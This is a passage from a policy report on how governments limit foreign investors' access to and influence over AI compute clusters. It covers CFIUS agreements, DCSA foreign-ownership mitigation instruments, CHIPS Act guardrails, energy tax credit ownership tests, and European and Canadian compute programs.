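| Later purchases | The fund needs approval before it acquires more shares or rights |

SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, accepted several such terms in 2013 when it bought control of Sprint, an American phone network. The US government gained the right to approve one of Sprint's directors and to review its purchases of network equipment, and SoftBank agreed to remove Chinese equipment from a related network.

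The access clause is the main protection against an investor that wants information. The supplier clause matters more if the investor wants influence, for example to steer contracts toward a vendor it also owns. Both clauses depend on the security officer, whose salary the company pays, so the agencies' right to approve the officer is a useful safeguard. CFIUS can also fine a company that breaks the agreement, and for riskier owners it can require a proxy board, which takes over the owner's votes.

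An agreement can address only the risk that the foreign investment creates. If a cluster has weak passwords and no limit on outgoing data, CFIUS cannot use a 20% shareholder as a reason to rewrite the cluster's whole security plan. Trump's 2025 policy narrows the agreements further by favoring concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time over permanent obligations. This approach works for removing a router but works badly for access limits, which the cluster needs for as long as the fund has a director on the board.

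### The US Steel golden share

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, bought U.S. Steel in June 2025 for nearly $15 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase in January, but President Trump ordered a new review and let it proceed under a national security agreement. The terms included a "golden share", which gives the US government vetoes but no dividends.

The president can veto moving U.S. Steel's headquarters from Pittsburgh, changing the company's name, transferring production or jobs abroad, closing certain plants, or reducing the $11 billion that Nippon Steel promised to invest by 2028. The president also appoints one director. In September 2025, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel slabs at an Illinois plant after the administration reportedly threatened to use the veto.

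A foreign investor with these rights would very likely control U.S. Steel under CFIUS's rules, which list "a special share" as one source of control and the closing of production facilities as one of the decisions relevant to control. In effect, the government obtained a form of control over an American company as a condition of letting a foreign investor own it.

A similar share in an AI company could let the government veto the sale of a cluster, the transfer of model weights abroad or a change of tenant. It would be more flexible than a contract that had to list every forbidden act in advance. But most of the U.S. Steel vetoes protect jobs and investment rather than guard against espionage, and a president with the same power over an AI company could use it to influence which customers it served. Nippon Steel also had unusually little bargaining power because one president had already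 blocked its purchase, whereas a fund with 20% of a data center could invest elsewhere.

### Faster reviews for friendly investors

The America First Investment Policy promised tighter scrutiny of Chinese investment and a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries. In return, investors from those countries must "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries" (quoted in HSF Kramer, *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). CFIUS has run a pilot with some of its most frequent filers since May 2025, and in February 2026 it sought public comments on a full Known Investor Program. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that the Treasury expected to start the full program in 2027.

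Under the proposed Known Investor Program, investors would answer a long questionnaire before they had a particular deal to file, so that CFIUS could spend less time investigating them later. To qualify, they would need at least three filings in the past three years, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* also lists as requirements a clean compliance record and limited ties to adversary countries through owners, managers, staff and suppliers. Investors would disclose partners and business in those countries, foreign government subsidies, and where they get their hardware and software, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Proposes CFIUS Known Investor Program*. The program would not change which deals CFIUS can review or the legal process for reviewing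 them.

The filing requirement favors large, active funds. Emirati investors submitted 61 notices from 2023 to 2025, third after China and Japan if Hong Kong counts as China, so some of them probably have enough filings. Their ties to China are harder to assess. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson 2025) cites a report that after G42 agreed to give up its Chinese investments, they moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund. A promise that covered only G42 would have achieved almost nothing, even if G42 kept it, because Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser, oversees both. The questionnaire therefore needs to cover other companies controlled by the same person, including those that do not plan to invest in the United States.

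### MGX and SoftBank in Stargate

Stargate, the $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure for OpenAI, shows how little outsiders can learn about a review. When Trump announced it in January 2025, its initial equity partners were OpenAI, Oracle and two foreign investors, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. SoftBank took financial responsibility for the project, and its founder, Masayoshi Son, became Stargate's chairman.

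It is unclear whether CFIUS has reviewed either investment. The law requires it to keep filings confidential, including the fact that they exist, so the lack of an announcement is not evidence either way. A presidential prohibition, however, would have been public.

CFIUS's power over Stargate depends on details that the announcement left out. MGX's investment might give it a board seat, technical information or neither. CFIUS can review a new joint venture for control only if a partner contributes an existing US business that a foreign partner could then control. If Stargate only built new data centers, CFIUS might not have been able to review its creation on that basis. A stake in Stargate also does not necessarily include ownership of every site that carries its name, since Oracle owns the one at Abilene.

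These details matter because the sums are large. Adamson reports that the UAE pledged in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion in American AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing over ten years.

### The hypothetical fund

The sovereign fund probably lacks control of the hypothetical company if an American company holds most of the other 80% and the fund has its one director but no vetoes beyond the standard protections. If thousands of small shareholders held that 80% instead, the fund might dominate the votes and could then have control.

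| Facts | Can CFIUS review the stake? | Must the parties file? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company only rents out a building and chips it bought | Probably not | No |
| The company designs export-controlled chips | Yes | Yes, if exporting them to the fund's country needs a license |
| The data center is at a submarine cable landing point | Yes | No, because 20% is below the 25% threshold |
| The data center is at a landing point and the fund buys 25% | Yes | Yes |
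| The fund can veto the dismissal of senior executives | Yes, in any business | Not for that reason alone |

In the first row's case, a foreign government could have a director on the board of the company that owns a $9 billion training cluster on federal land, and CFIUS might have no power to review the investment. The rules on land would not give it that power, because they apply to foreign buyers and tenants, and the company signing the lease is American unless the fund controls it.

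In the second and third rows, the fund could avoid review by giving up its board seat and any access to technical information. That would be good for security and cost the government nothing. The fund could later ask for the seat back, but CFIUS could then review the change.

### Whether the funding agency needs its own condition

Some investors and officials would prefer to leave foreign ownership to CFIUS. The committee can draw on intelligence that a land office at Oak Ridge does not have, and its members already include the departments that own the sites. A second set of rules could contradict CFIUS's conditions. A fund that has accepted a national security agreement might reasonably object if the Energy Department then demanded different directors and another auditor. Duplicate reviews would also undermine the fast track for friendly investors.

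This argument is convincing for deals that CFIUS reviews. It fails for the many deals CFIUS cannot review, including the first row of the table, most loans and much new construction. The safe harbor is also a problem over a 50-year lease. If CFIUS cleared the fund in 2027 and the fund's government formed a close AI partnership with China in 2032, CFIUS could not reopen the deal for that reason. A landlord could still act if the lease allowed it. The Oak Ridge solicitation, for example, provides for reviews of foreign influence throughout the lease.

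The funding agency therefore needs its own condition, but it can be narrow. The agency could require the operator to disclose its investors, give notice before any of them gains new rights, and file with CFIUS whenever CFIUS has jurisdiction. It could accept any terms CFIUS sets and impose its own access limits where CFIUS sets none. Under the earlier assumptions, driving the sovereign fund away would raise the company's capital costs by $360 million over ten years. Keeping the fund's director out of the security committee would cost far less and remove much of the reason to worry about the fund.

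## Limiting a foreign owner's control through mitigation agreements

Foreign-owned companies can do classified work for the Pentagon. BAE Systems Inc., the US arm of a British company, builds the Army's Bradley fighting vehicle under an agreement that keeps its parent away from classified information. Such agreements are the most developed model for limits a funding agency might place on a foreign shareholder's access. The agency would need to adapt them, because most AI clusters hold no classified information.

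Under the industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, a company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign party has the power to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power counts even if the foreign party never uses it. A company under FOCI can't get a facility clearance until the government accepts measures that reduce or remove the risk. DCSA negotiates those measures for the Defense Department and, according to GAO, 35 other agencies.

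### The disclosure form

A company first completes Standard Form 328, the Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests, which covers foreign shareholders, directors, contracts, debts and income. A "yes" does not automatically put the company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then has to decide how much the answer matters. A company with no foreign shareholders can still have something to report, such as a major foreign contract that would bring in a substantial share of its revenue (Holland & Knight, 2024). The operator of an AI cluster that earned half its income from one foreign tenant would have to report that contract.

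DCSA considers the size of the stake, its source (traced through each parent company to the ultimate owner), and whether a foreign government holds any of it. It also considers records of espionage against American targets, the company's record of obeying US law, the sensitivity of the information, and any security agreements with the owner's country. Its counterintelligence analysts look for foreign intelligence threats linked to the owners, according to DCSA's *Section 847 Expanding FOCI 2024* (2024). The rule does not weight these factors, so two funds with identical 10% stakes could face different terms.

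If the foreign influence comes from something other than shares, the company may have to change or end a foreign loan, find other sources of income, or separate the division that does classified work. A cleared company must also notify DCSA when it begins negotiating a sale to a foreign buyer, and submit a plan for dealing with the FOCI. The notice is required even when a CFIUS filing is voluntary, and the DCSA and CFIUS reviews can run at the same time.

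### The five instruments

| Instrument | Position of the foreign owner | Owner's seats on the board | Limits on the company's classified work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board resolution | Too few votes for a board seat | None | None |
| Security control agreement | A board seat, but not control | At least one | None |
| Special security agreement | Ownership or control | One or two, always a minority | May need extra approval for the most sensitive secrets |
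| Proxy agreement | Ownership or control | None; three Americans vote its shares | None |
| Voting trust | Ownership or control | None; three Americans hold its shares | None |

A board resolution is little more than a formal promise. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British investor that holds 10% of the votes and cannot appoint a director. The board identifies the investor and its shares, and certifies each year that the company can keep the investor away from classified information. The investor keeps its ordinary votes. A variant, the special board resolution, is the most common measure in practice, according to *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by the security consultancy ISI.

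Under a security control agreement, the foreign owner's director takes part in ordinary business decisions but has no right to see classified information. DCSA's example is a Danish company with 25% of the votes and a right to board representation. The US company must appoint at least one outside director, a cleared US citizen living in the United States with no previous connection to the company or the owner. Outside directors and cleared executives on the board form a government security committee, which oversees the classified work without the owner's director. Because Americans still control the company, it can handle classified information at any level for which it is cleared.

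A special security agreement extends this arrangement to a company that the foreign owner controls. In DCSA's model, the board has three outside directors, one or two cleared executives, and one or two directors who represent the owner. The owner keeps its rights over the business, but the outside directors monitor how it uses them. Because the owner has this say, the company may need a national interest determination before it can see "proscribed information", which includes Top Secret material, data on nuclear weapons and communications-security material. The National Security Agency must agree to a determination that involves communications security, which could matter to a cluster that wanted the government's strongest encryption devices. Congress has removed the need for a determination for some companies with owners in close allies such as Britain.

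Proxy agreements limit the owner's control much more. The owner hands its votes to three cleared US citizens whom DCSA has approved. They join the board, choose the other directors and run the company independently. The owner still receives the profits, and under DCSA's model agreement the proxy holders need the owner's approval to sell a substantial part of the company's assets, pledge its stock, merge or reorganize it, dissolve it, or file for bankruptcy. They may also consult the owner where the agreement allows it. The company can compete for any classified contract, but it must be able to survive financially without the owner.

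A voting trust works almost the same way as a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to three trustees. Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts all expire after five years, which gives the government a regular chance to change the terms.

### The supporting plans

An agreement that covered only board seats would achieve little if the owner's engineers could log in to the company's servers. DCSA therefore attaches detailed plans to the agreement, and does not treat the agreement as final until it has approved the plans it requires. The company can later revise a plan without renegotiating the whole agreement.

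The electronic communications plan includes a diagram of every network that marks shared networks separately from those the owner cannot access. It covers email, phone and video calls, as well as remote administration and maintenance. Remote administration may be the most important of these for a data center, since a parent company's IT department could otherwise access the cluster while doing routine support.

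The affiliated operations plan covers shared services. If the owner provides payroll or legal services, or the two companies buy from each other, the contractor has to describe the arrangement and the controls it will apply. At an AI cluster, the plan would also need to cover computing time that the owner's other companies rent.

A special security agreement lets the government security committee decide how much notice it needs for routine business visits by the owner's staff, but a proxy agreement has no category for routine visits. A separate facilities plan covers location, because a contractor generally cannot share an address with its foreign parent or the parent's affiliates. A fund that owned the contractor would probably break this rule if its cloud company rented part of the contractor's data hall.

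The technology control plan uses badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep non-citizens away from information they are not authorized to see. It covers employees as well as visitors, so it would affect many researchers if an agency copied it unchanged.

### The hypothetical cluster at 20% and 60%

If the company that owns the 300-megawatt cluster won a classified contract, the sovereign fund, which has 20% of the shares and one director, would most likely face a security control agreement. Its director could still vote on the budget and new buildings. The company would add an outside director and create a security committee that the fund's director could not join.

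If the fund then raised its stake to 60%, it would become the majority owner. Slides from NDIA, a defense industry association, list a special security agreement or a proxy agreement for cases of majority ownership or effective control.

| Fund's position | Likely instrument | Fund's seats on the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20%, with no right to a director | Board resolution | None |
| 20%, with one director | Security control agreement | One |
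| 60%, Secret work | Special security agreement | One or two of five to seven |
| 60%, Top Secret work without a national interest determination | Proxy agreement or voting trust | None |

Under a special security agreement, the fund could own 60% of the company and hold two of the six board seats. Under a proxy agreement, it would have no directors. If shareholders had paid the full $9 billion, the fund would have put in $5.4 billion for a share of the profits and a say in a few major transactions. The fund's government ownership, and any close ties its government had with China, would make the stricter proxy agreement more likely.

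Even a proxy agreement could leave the fund with leverage. The federal rule allows such agreements to require the owner's approval for mortgages and other pledges of the company's assets. A company that borrows against its chips to pay for the next building might then need the fund's consent. By refusing, the fund could stop the cluster from growing, even though it would know nothing about the models in training.

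### Section 847 and unclassified contracts

Congress decided in 2019 that ownership could also be a risk in unclassified work. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 directed the Pentagon to collect ownership information from companies with contracts above $5 million. The rule that would add this requirement to contracts was due in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. The Pentagon proposed it in the Federal Register on May 7, 2026, and took comments until July 6.

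Under the proposal, bidders would file Form 328 and identify their beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own them. Contracting officers could not award, modify or extend a covered contract unless DCSA's system listed the company as eligible. If a company had a risk it could reduce, it would have 90 days after the award to carry out the required measures. If a later change in ownership might put the company under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the new owner. The same duties would apply to subcontractors above the $5 million threshold.

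ISI's *FOCI Expansion Rule* (2026) reported in July that DCSA expected a final rule by October 1, although the agency was still preparing the computer system for it. No final rule seems to have appeared by that date.

The rule would greatly increase DCSA's workload. The Pentagon estimates that it could affect 37,740 companies, and Pillsbury expects the number of companies DCSA covers each year to grow from about 2,000 to more than 40,000. DCSA had 479 industrial security staff in fiscal year 2025. If all of them worked only on ownership, each would handle more than 80 companies a year.

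Most AI clusters would probably fall outside the rule. The Army is not buying goods or services when it leases out its land. A company that sold the Pentagon ordinary cloud computing could also be exempt, because commercial products and services are covered only if a senior official finds a security risk from "sensitive data, systems, or processes". The Pentagon had not chosen that official when it published the proposal. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reported complaints that the commercial exemption was unclear and that the rule could delay purchases.

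### Adapting the agreements to commercial clusters

A lease could reasonably start with the phrase "sensitive data, systems, or processes", since it could include model weights, the machines that hold them and the know-how behind them. But model weights don't carry markings as classified documents do, so the lease would have to list what the owner may not see. The list might include weights, training code, encryption keys, security audits, chip inventories and records of what each customer runs.

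If the list of withheld information were too broad, the fund's director would be unable to judge a $1.8 billion investment. The director could reasonably see total revenue, construction costs and the amount of capacity sold, but not network designs or a named customer's use of the chips. Ordinary defense agreements do not make this distinction, because most commercial information in a contractor's board papers is not classified. But for an AI cluster, an expansion plan may be among the more valuable things a director could pass on.

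The restrictions should also cover the fund's employees and representatives, whatever their citizenship, rather than all non-citizens on the staff. An American who works for the fund is a more obvious channel for its influence than a Canadian researcher who has never dealt with it.

At a rented site, limits on the landlord's board protect only the buildings, doors and maintenance systems. If a fund held shares in both the landlord and the AI developer, the developer's board would need limits too.

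The government also needs someone to negotiate and supervise the agreement. A land office has little experience with this, and DCSA's clearance role gives it no authority over a cluster without classified work. The government could divide the job as the Pentagon's policy does for unclassified contracts. DCSA assesses the ownership and the contracting officer decides whether mitigation is necessary, according to JD Supra's *Preparing for DoD's Upcoming DFARS Rule on Beneficial Ownership and FOCI Vetting*. But this would let an official who wants to sign a lease decide whether to impose terms that might drive away the tenant's investor. An agency could require a more senior official to approve any decision to reject DCSA's advice.

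In the defense industry, the contractor normally pays for its outside directors and separate networks. The Pentagon treated the technical cost of mitigation as outside the scope of its section 847 proposal, so its published estimates can't be used to estimate the total. Suppose three outside directors cost $200,000 each a year, a security officer costs $300,000, and separate systems and audits cost $1.5 million. Mitigation would then cost $2.4 million a year, or $24 million over ten years, compared with the $360 million cost of replacing the fund's money. The company could reasonably ask the fund to cover the $24 million, because the fund's board seat makes the mitigation necessary.

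### What audits have found

Official audits have repeatedly found weak oversight. In 2005, GAO concluded that the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, depended on contractors to report their own foreign connections. This is a serious weakness because the process starts with a form, and the companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to leave information off it.

The agency began to check the forms itself after a 2009 trial suggested that companies were underreporting. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Assessment of DoD Processes in Support of Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the agency reviewed forms from more than 1,500 companies in fiscal year 2012. About 9% of the companies seeking a clearance had FOCI issues that they had not reported. This is evidence that companies underreport and that checking partly remedies the problem, because the agency caught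 these companies before it cleared them. Leasing agencies should adopt the independent check as well as the form.

The inspector general also found a significant backlog of national interest determinations. GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) reported that the agency had strengthened its process for identifying foreign influence but had limited resources.

Staffing remained a problem. DCSA completed only about a third of its required security reviews in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO's 2026 audit. Reviews rose from 3,618 that year to 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, out of more than 12,500 cleared facilities. DCSA lists it as a key risk when a foreign-owned or foreign-influenced facility goes more than 18 months without a review. Its officials told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more security weaknesses for each year a review was delayed. The federal rule also requires DCSA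 to meet at least once a year with the security committee of any company under the four stricter instruments, though meeting with directors is a poor substitute for inspecting the facility.

These audits measure supervision and provide much less evidence of how often foreign owners obtain secrets. GAO sorts the security violations it counted by type, such as classified data on an unclassified system, rather than by who owned the company. Public examples of a foreign parent defeating one of these agreements are hard to find. The agreements may work well, or the failures may be secret or undetected.

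### Influence that survives an agreement

Critics argue that an owner can keep considerable influence without breaking any of these rules, partly through appointments. The inspector general noted that the foreign owner nominates the outside directors under a special security agreement, subject to government approval. DCSA can reject a nominee with a conflict of interest, but it is harder to reject a qualified one whom the owner expects to be agreeable. Outside directors attend quarterly meetings, according to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, while the owner's managers may talk to the company every day.

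A majority owner can also influence the company through money. It can refuse to finance an expansion or insist on higher dividends, so executives who want to expand will try to keep it happy. This pressure would be stronger at an AI cluster than at a typical factory because chips age quickly and the company constantly needs new capital. The company becomes dependent in a similar way if the owner also controls a supplier of its power equipment or network hardware. The affiliated operations plan discloses such links to the government, and DCSA can refuse to approve them, but it has to notice that the company has no realistic alternative.

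Defenders reply that the strict instruments have kept foreign-owned suppliers available to the Pentagon for decades. More than 350 companies were under mitigation in 2014, and Holland & Knight (2022) put the number of facilities at more than 600. These counts show that many investors accept the terms, though the two figures use different units and so don't measure growth exactly. But in 1992 the French company Thomson-CSF gave up its attempt to buy the missile business of LTV, an American contractor, after the Pentagon insisted on a proxy agreement.

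The defenders have the better case for companies like BAE, the kind the system was built around. BAE's American business depends heavily on the Pentagon, so losing its clearance would ruin much of it, and its parent is in a country that shares intelligence with the United States. A commercial cluster with private customers has no clearance to lose, and a Gulf sovereign fund may have business in China that it values as much as its American investment. At a 20% stake, a version of the security control agreement would still cost little and would close the main channel for information, the board papers. At 60%, an agency without DCSA's leverage would be safer requiring a proxy agreement from the start, because it might not be able to impose one later.

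## Foreign-ownership limits written into subsidy programs

A mitigation agreement lets a foreign owner keep its stake if it accepts limits, while subsidy laws usually deny money to companies with certain owners. Some of these laws also restrict what a recipient may do abroad after it takes the money. The most detailed American example funds chip factories, not AI clusters.

### The CHIPS Act guardrails

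The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. NIST's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023), the program's final rule, details the act's restrictions on foreign dealings, known as guardrails.

The money cannot go to a "foreign entity of concern". The term covers any company with its legal home or main office in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It also covers a company anywhere else if the government of one of those countries holds at least 25% of its votes, board seats or equity, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by several owners from those countries count together, so five Chinese companies with 5% each reach the threshold. Companies on certain US blacklists are foreign entities of concern whoever owns them. Individuals count only while they are in one of the four countries, so an Iranian working in Russia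 is covered, but a Chinese national lawfully working in the United States is not.

Recipients also cannot spend the money on goods or services from such an entity, according to NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Two further restrictions apply to recipients' own business abroad.

| | Expanding chip production | Joint research and licensing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the rule bans | New factories in a country of concern, and additions that raise an existing factory's capacity there by more than 5% | Knowingly doing research with a foreign entity of concern, or licensing know-how to it, on listed technologies |
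| How long | Ten years from the award | The term of the award |
| Main exceptions | Older ("legacy") chips, within limits | Patents, technical standards, in-house research, customer support |
| Who must comply | The recipient and its corporate group | The recipient, with extra terms for related companies |
| Penalty | Recovery of the full award, unless the Commerce Secretary accepts a mitigation agreement | Recovery of the full award |

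A company can expand an existing legacy-chip factory by less than 10%. It can build a new one, or expand an existing one further, only if at least 85% of the factory's output, by value, ends up in products used in a country of concern. Legacy logic chips are those of the 28-nanometer generation or older, which are far less advanced than the chips in AI clusters.

Suppose a company that already owns a factory in China receives a $1 billion subsidy in 2025. The agreement records the factory's capacity as 500,000 wafers a year (wafers are the silicon discs on which chips are made), and the factory's chips are too advanced to count as legacy. In 2028 the company plans a new cleanroom that would raise capacity by 6% to 530,000 wafers, which exceeds the 5% limit of 525,000.

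The company must notify the Commerce Secretary of the plan. The Secretary has 90 days to make an initial decision, the company has 14 days to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has 60 days to respond. If the Secretary still rejects the plan, the company has 45 days to certify that it has dropped it. If it builds anyway, it owes the government the full $1 billion.

Interest on that debt starts only when the Secretary issues the final notification, so a company that secretly broke the rule in 2026 and was caught in 2031 would have had the money interest-free for five years. The same 6% increase would be legal if it came from faster machines in the existing cleanroom, because the rule counts only growth from added space or production lines.

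### What companies objected to

NIST received 27 comments on its first draft, many of them from chip companies and their trade associations. The commenters mostly supported the draft's aims but criticized its definitions.

The companies won several changes. The draft had treated any expansion worth $100,000 as significant, a tiny sum in an industry where factories cost billions. NIST dropped the figure and left the threshold to each company's agreement. It exempted patent licensing because patents are already public, and work on international standards because American companies would otherwise have had to leave meetings that Chinese companies attend. It also switched from counting equipment to counting cleanroom space, a concession that made the rule easier to monitor.

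NIST refused to raise the 5% limit or to lower the 85% threshold to 50% or 70%. It also refused to limit the research ban to technology already under export controls, arguing that a company taking public money should meet a higher standard. Companies complained that they often do not know where their chips end up after distributors resell them. NIST replied that the companies could develop ways to find out.

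The final rule was stricter than the draft in some places. NIST added the combined 25% test to address the worry that several Chinese investors could each stay just below the limit. It also let the Secretary recover money if a parent or sister company did the forbidden research. Otherwise, a corporation could have collected the award through one subsidiary and worked with a Chinese partner through another.

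The final rule defined a material expansion as growth at an existing factory, which left it unclear whether a completely new factory counted. So NIST amended the definition within months to include new factories.

These restrictions seem to have cost little. NIST estimated that they would affect fewer than ten companies and that reviewing those companies' notifications would cost the government about $110,000 a year. It expected to do little monitoring because chip factories take years to build and the trade press reports on them.

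An AI version would be harder to monitor. A recipient could not easily hide a new training cluster in China, but it could rent computing time there or share know-how in a video call. The research ban would also need rewriting. NIST refused to exempt fundamental research, and every Chinese university is a foreign entity of concern because its legal home is in China. Under the same ban for AI, a developer could lose its whole award if its staff knowingly co-wrote a paper on a listed technology with researchers at a Chinese university. An agency would do better to list a few sensitive subjects, such as the security of model weights and the design of training clusters, and to make the penalty proportionate.

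### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted most of Intel's remaining CHIPS support into shares. According to Intel (2025), the government invested $8.9 billion for about 10% of the company. About $5.7 billion of this was still due under Intel's main award, and the rest was for Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military.

The terms of Intel's August 22 deal at first suggested that the guardrails might disappear. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors about the deal, states that the Commerce Department would treat Intel's obligations under the main award as discharged "to the maximum extent permissible under applicable law". Notebookcheck reported that officials would remove the clawback terms on money already paid.

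According to a second notice, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the amendment of August 27, the department removed the construction milestones, the workforce requirements and its claim to a share of the profits, but kept the guardrails. These limit Intel's expansion in certain foreign countries and its joint research, and restrict selling control of Intel to a foreign entity of concern. If Intel breaks them, the department may still demand repayment of some or all of the money. The clawbacks it removed were therefore probably the ones tied to milestones and other commercial terms. Congress had written the main guardrails into the statute, so the department could not remove them by agreement with Intel.

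The shares themselves add little to the government's control over Intel. The government must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on a few matters such as the company's relationship with the government. It also received warrants to buy more shares at $20 each if Intel's stake in its own chip-making business falls below 51%. The warrants discourage Intel from selling that much of the business to any buyer, American or foreign. As a shareholder, the government would bear about a tenth of the loss if it recovered the award, which gives it a small reason not to.

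### Prohibited foreign entities and the power supply

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025, applies ownership tests to six energy tax credits. The credits cover existing nuclear plants, new low-carbon power plants and large batteries, all of which can supply data centers, though none of the credits pays for a data center directly. The tests don't affect a cluster that runs on an ordinary gas plant because the plant gets no credit.

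The law denies the credits to a "prohibited foreign entity". The first kind is a "specified foreign entity", which the New York State Bar Association (2026) describes in a report asking the Treasury for clearer rules. This kind includes companies on certain US lists, the governments of the same four countries, companies with their legal home or main office in those countries, and companies majority-owned by any of these.

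A company with no such owner in control can still lose the credits through weaker links. If its shares do not trade publicly, these are the limits:

| Link to specified foreign entities | Level that triggers the ban |
| --- | --- |
| Shares held by one of them | 25% |
| Shares held by all of them together | 40% |
| Debt issued to them | 15% |
| Direct authority to appoint a director or senior executive | Any |

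The debt limit applies to lenders, which ownership rules usually ignore. Suppose a company borrows $500 million to build batteries for the hypothetical cluster, including $80 million from a Chinese state bank. The bank has no shares or vote, but the company loses its tax credit because the bank holds 16% of its debt. Burton (2025) reports that borrowers now ask their lenders to promise that they are not, and will not become, specified foreign entities.

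It is unclear whether the test covers a loan that an American bank makes and later sells to a Chinese bank. Burton describes the test as covering debt that such an entity holds, but the statute refers to debt "issued" to it. The New York State Bar Association asked the Treasury to clarify this and to explain how a borrower can prove who its lenders and shareholders are.

A contract can have the same effect as a shareholding. For the clean-electricity and manufacturing credits, a company is under "effective control" if it pays a specified foreign entity through a contract that gives that entity certain powers, such as an unrestricted right to decide when a power plant runs. The rules are especially strict for technology licenses, which count as effective control if they let the foreign company collect royalties after the tenth year or if they were signed or modified since July 4, 2025. A genuine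 purchase of the technology is exempt unless ownership later returns to the seller.

Chinese equipment can also cost a project its credit. The law compares the cost of acceptable equipment with the total:

(total cost of manufactured products − cost of those made by prohibited foreign entities) ÷ total cost of manufactured products

The ratio must reach a threshold that rises each year through 2029. For storage batteries that begin construction in 2026, the threshold is 55%. Suppose the cluster's batteries cost $200 million, including $150 million for manufactured products, of which $75 million worth come from Chinese companies. The ratio is 50%, so the project misses the threshold and loses the credit, which would be $60 million at the full 30% rate.

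Replacing $7.5 million of the Chinese parts with acceptable ones at the same price would raise the ratio to 55% and save the whole credit. The threshold gives a project close to it a strong reason to change suppliers, but gives a project far below it no reason to do so, because a partial improvement earns no credit.

The Treasury and the IRS explained how to calculate the ratio in a notice published in the IRS's *Bulletin No. 2026–11* (2026). The notice includes interim shortcuts, one of which lets a company rely on a certificate from its direct supplier. Pillsbury says the notice doesn't explain how to recognize effective control, and that companies may still need to check suppliers and contracts extensively.

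Congress hardly explained the law's purpose, so it is hard to judge whether the law works. The New York State Bar Association lists several possible purposes, including reducing dependence on Chinese energy equipment and keeping Chinese companies from collecting American subsidies. The equipment test suits the concern about dependence but is a poor test for espionage risk, because a cheap networked controller could be more dangerous than $75 million of battery cells.

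### Federal money for AI clusters in 2026

No published federal loan, guarantee or equity investment for an AI cluster in 2026 seems to carry foreign-ownership limits. Trump's July 2025 order set no condition on who owns the data centers that receive financial support. The closest equivalent is the Energy Department's offer of land at Oak Ridge, which requires majority domestic ownership and bans listed entities.

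The 2025 tax law applies its prohibited-foreign-entity test inconsistently. Companies can deduct the full cost of data center equipment in the first year without passing the test. A company that is 30% Chinese-owned could therefore lose the credit for the batteries outside its cluster but still write off the far more expensive chips inside it.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants Congress to attach conditions to every form of federal support for data centers. Its paper *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* cites the CHIPS research ban as a strong example of enforcement. It proposes requiring companies to name their ultimate owners and applying limits to a parent company together with all its subsidiaries and joint ventures. A company's own statement would not count as proof of compliance, and repayments would include interest.

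The institute mainly wants to protect the public from the costs of data centers, and it would prefer that Congress repeal many of the subsidies. Its ownership proposals would still be useful to an agency concerned only with security.

### Public compute programs outside the United States

American lawmakers usually worry about Chinese owners, while lawmakers elsewhere may worry about American ones. The 2018 CLOUD Act lets US authorities require American companies to hand over data they store abroad. The largest cloud companies are also American, so a rule favoring domestic owners in those countries mainly affects them.

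The European Union plans to support AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, through EuroHPC, a supercomputing partnership between the EU and national governments. The EU's member states amended EuroHPC's founding regulation in January 2026 to include gigafactories. Part of EuroHPC's money comes from two larger programs whose regulations allow limits on foreign ownership.

Regulation 2021/694 governs the Digital Europe Programme, which funds supercomputing and AI. For justified security reasons, officials can make companies controlled from outside the EU meet special security requirements before taking part. Regulation 2021/695, on the Horizon Europe research program, goes further by allowing officials to exclude companies that are based in the EU but controlled from a country outside the program when the EU's strategic assets, autonomy or security are at stake. The United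 States has not joined Horizon Europe, so an American cloud company's Irish subsidiary could be excluded, just as a Chinese company's could.

The regulations allow the EU to exclude foreign-controlled companies but do not automatically ban them, so it could run one competition that admits American-controlled companies and another that excludes them. This lets the EU judge each project individually, but a potential investor cannot tell from the regulations alone whether it will qualify.

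SecNumCloud, France's security qualification for cloud services, sets fixed limits on ownership by shareholders based outside the EU: 24% of the provider for any one shareholder and 39% for all of them together. These limits are almost identical to the 25% and 40% in the American tax law, but they apply to every owner from outside the EU, including an American pension fund, rather than to a list of adversaries.

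A government could make SecNumCloud qualification a condition of a subsidy. A provider that meets its foreign-ownership limits can still depend on a foreign supplier. For example, S3NS is controlled by the French defense firm Thales, not Google, but it has obtained the qualification for a service that depends on Google's software.

Canada has used a milder approach. Its AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for computing time, covers up to two-thirds of the cost of Canadian services but only half the cost of foreign ones. A company that spends C$3 million could get back C$2 million if it uses a Canadian provider, or C$1.5 million if it uses a foreign one. It can still choose an American provider if the service is worth the extra C$500,000.

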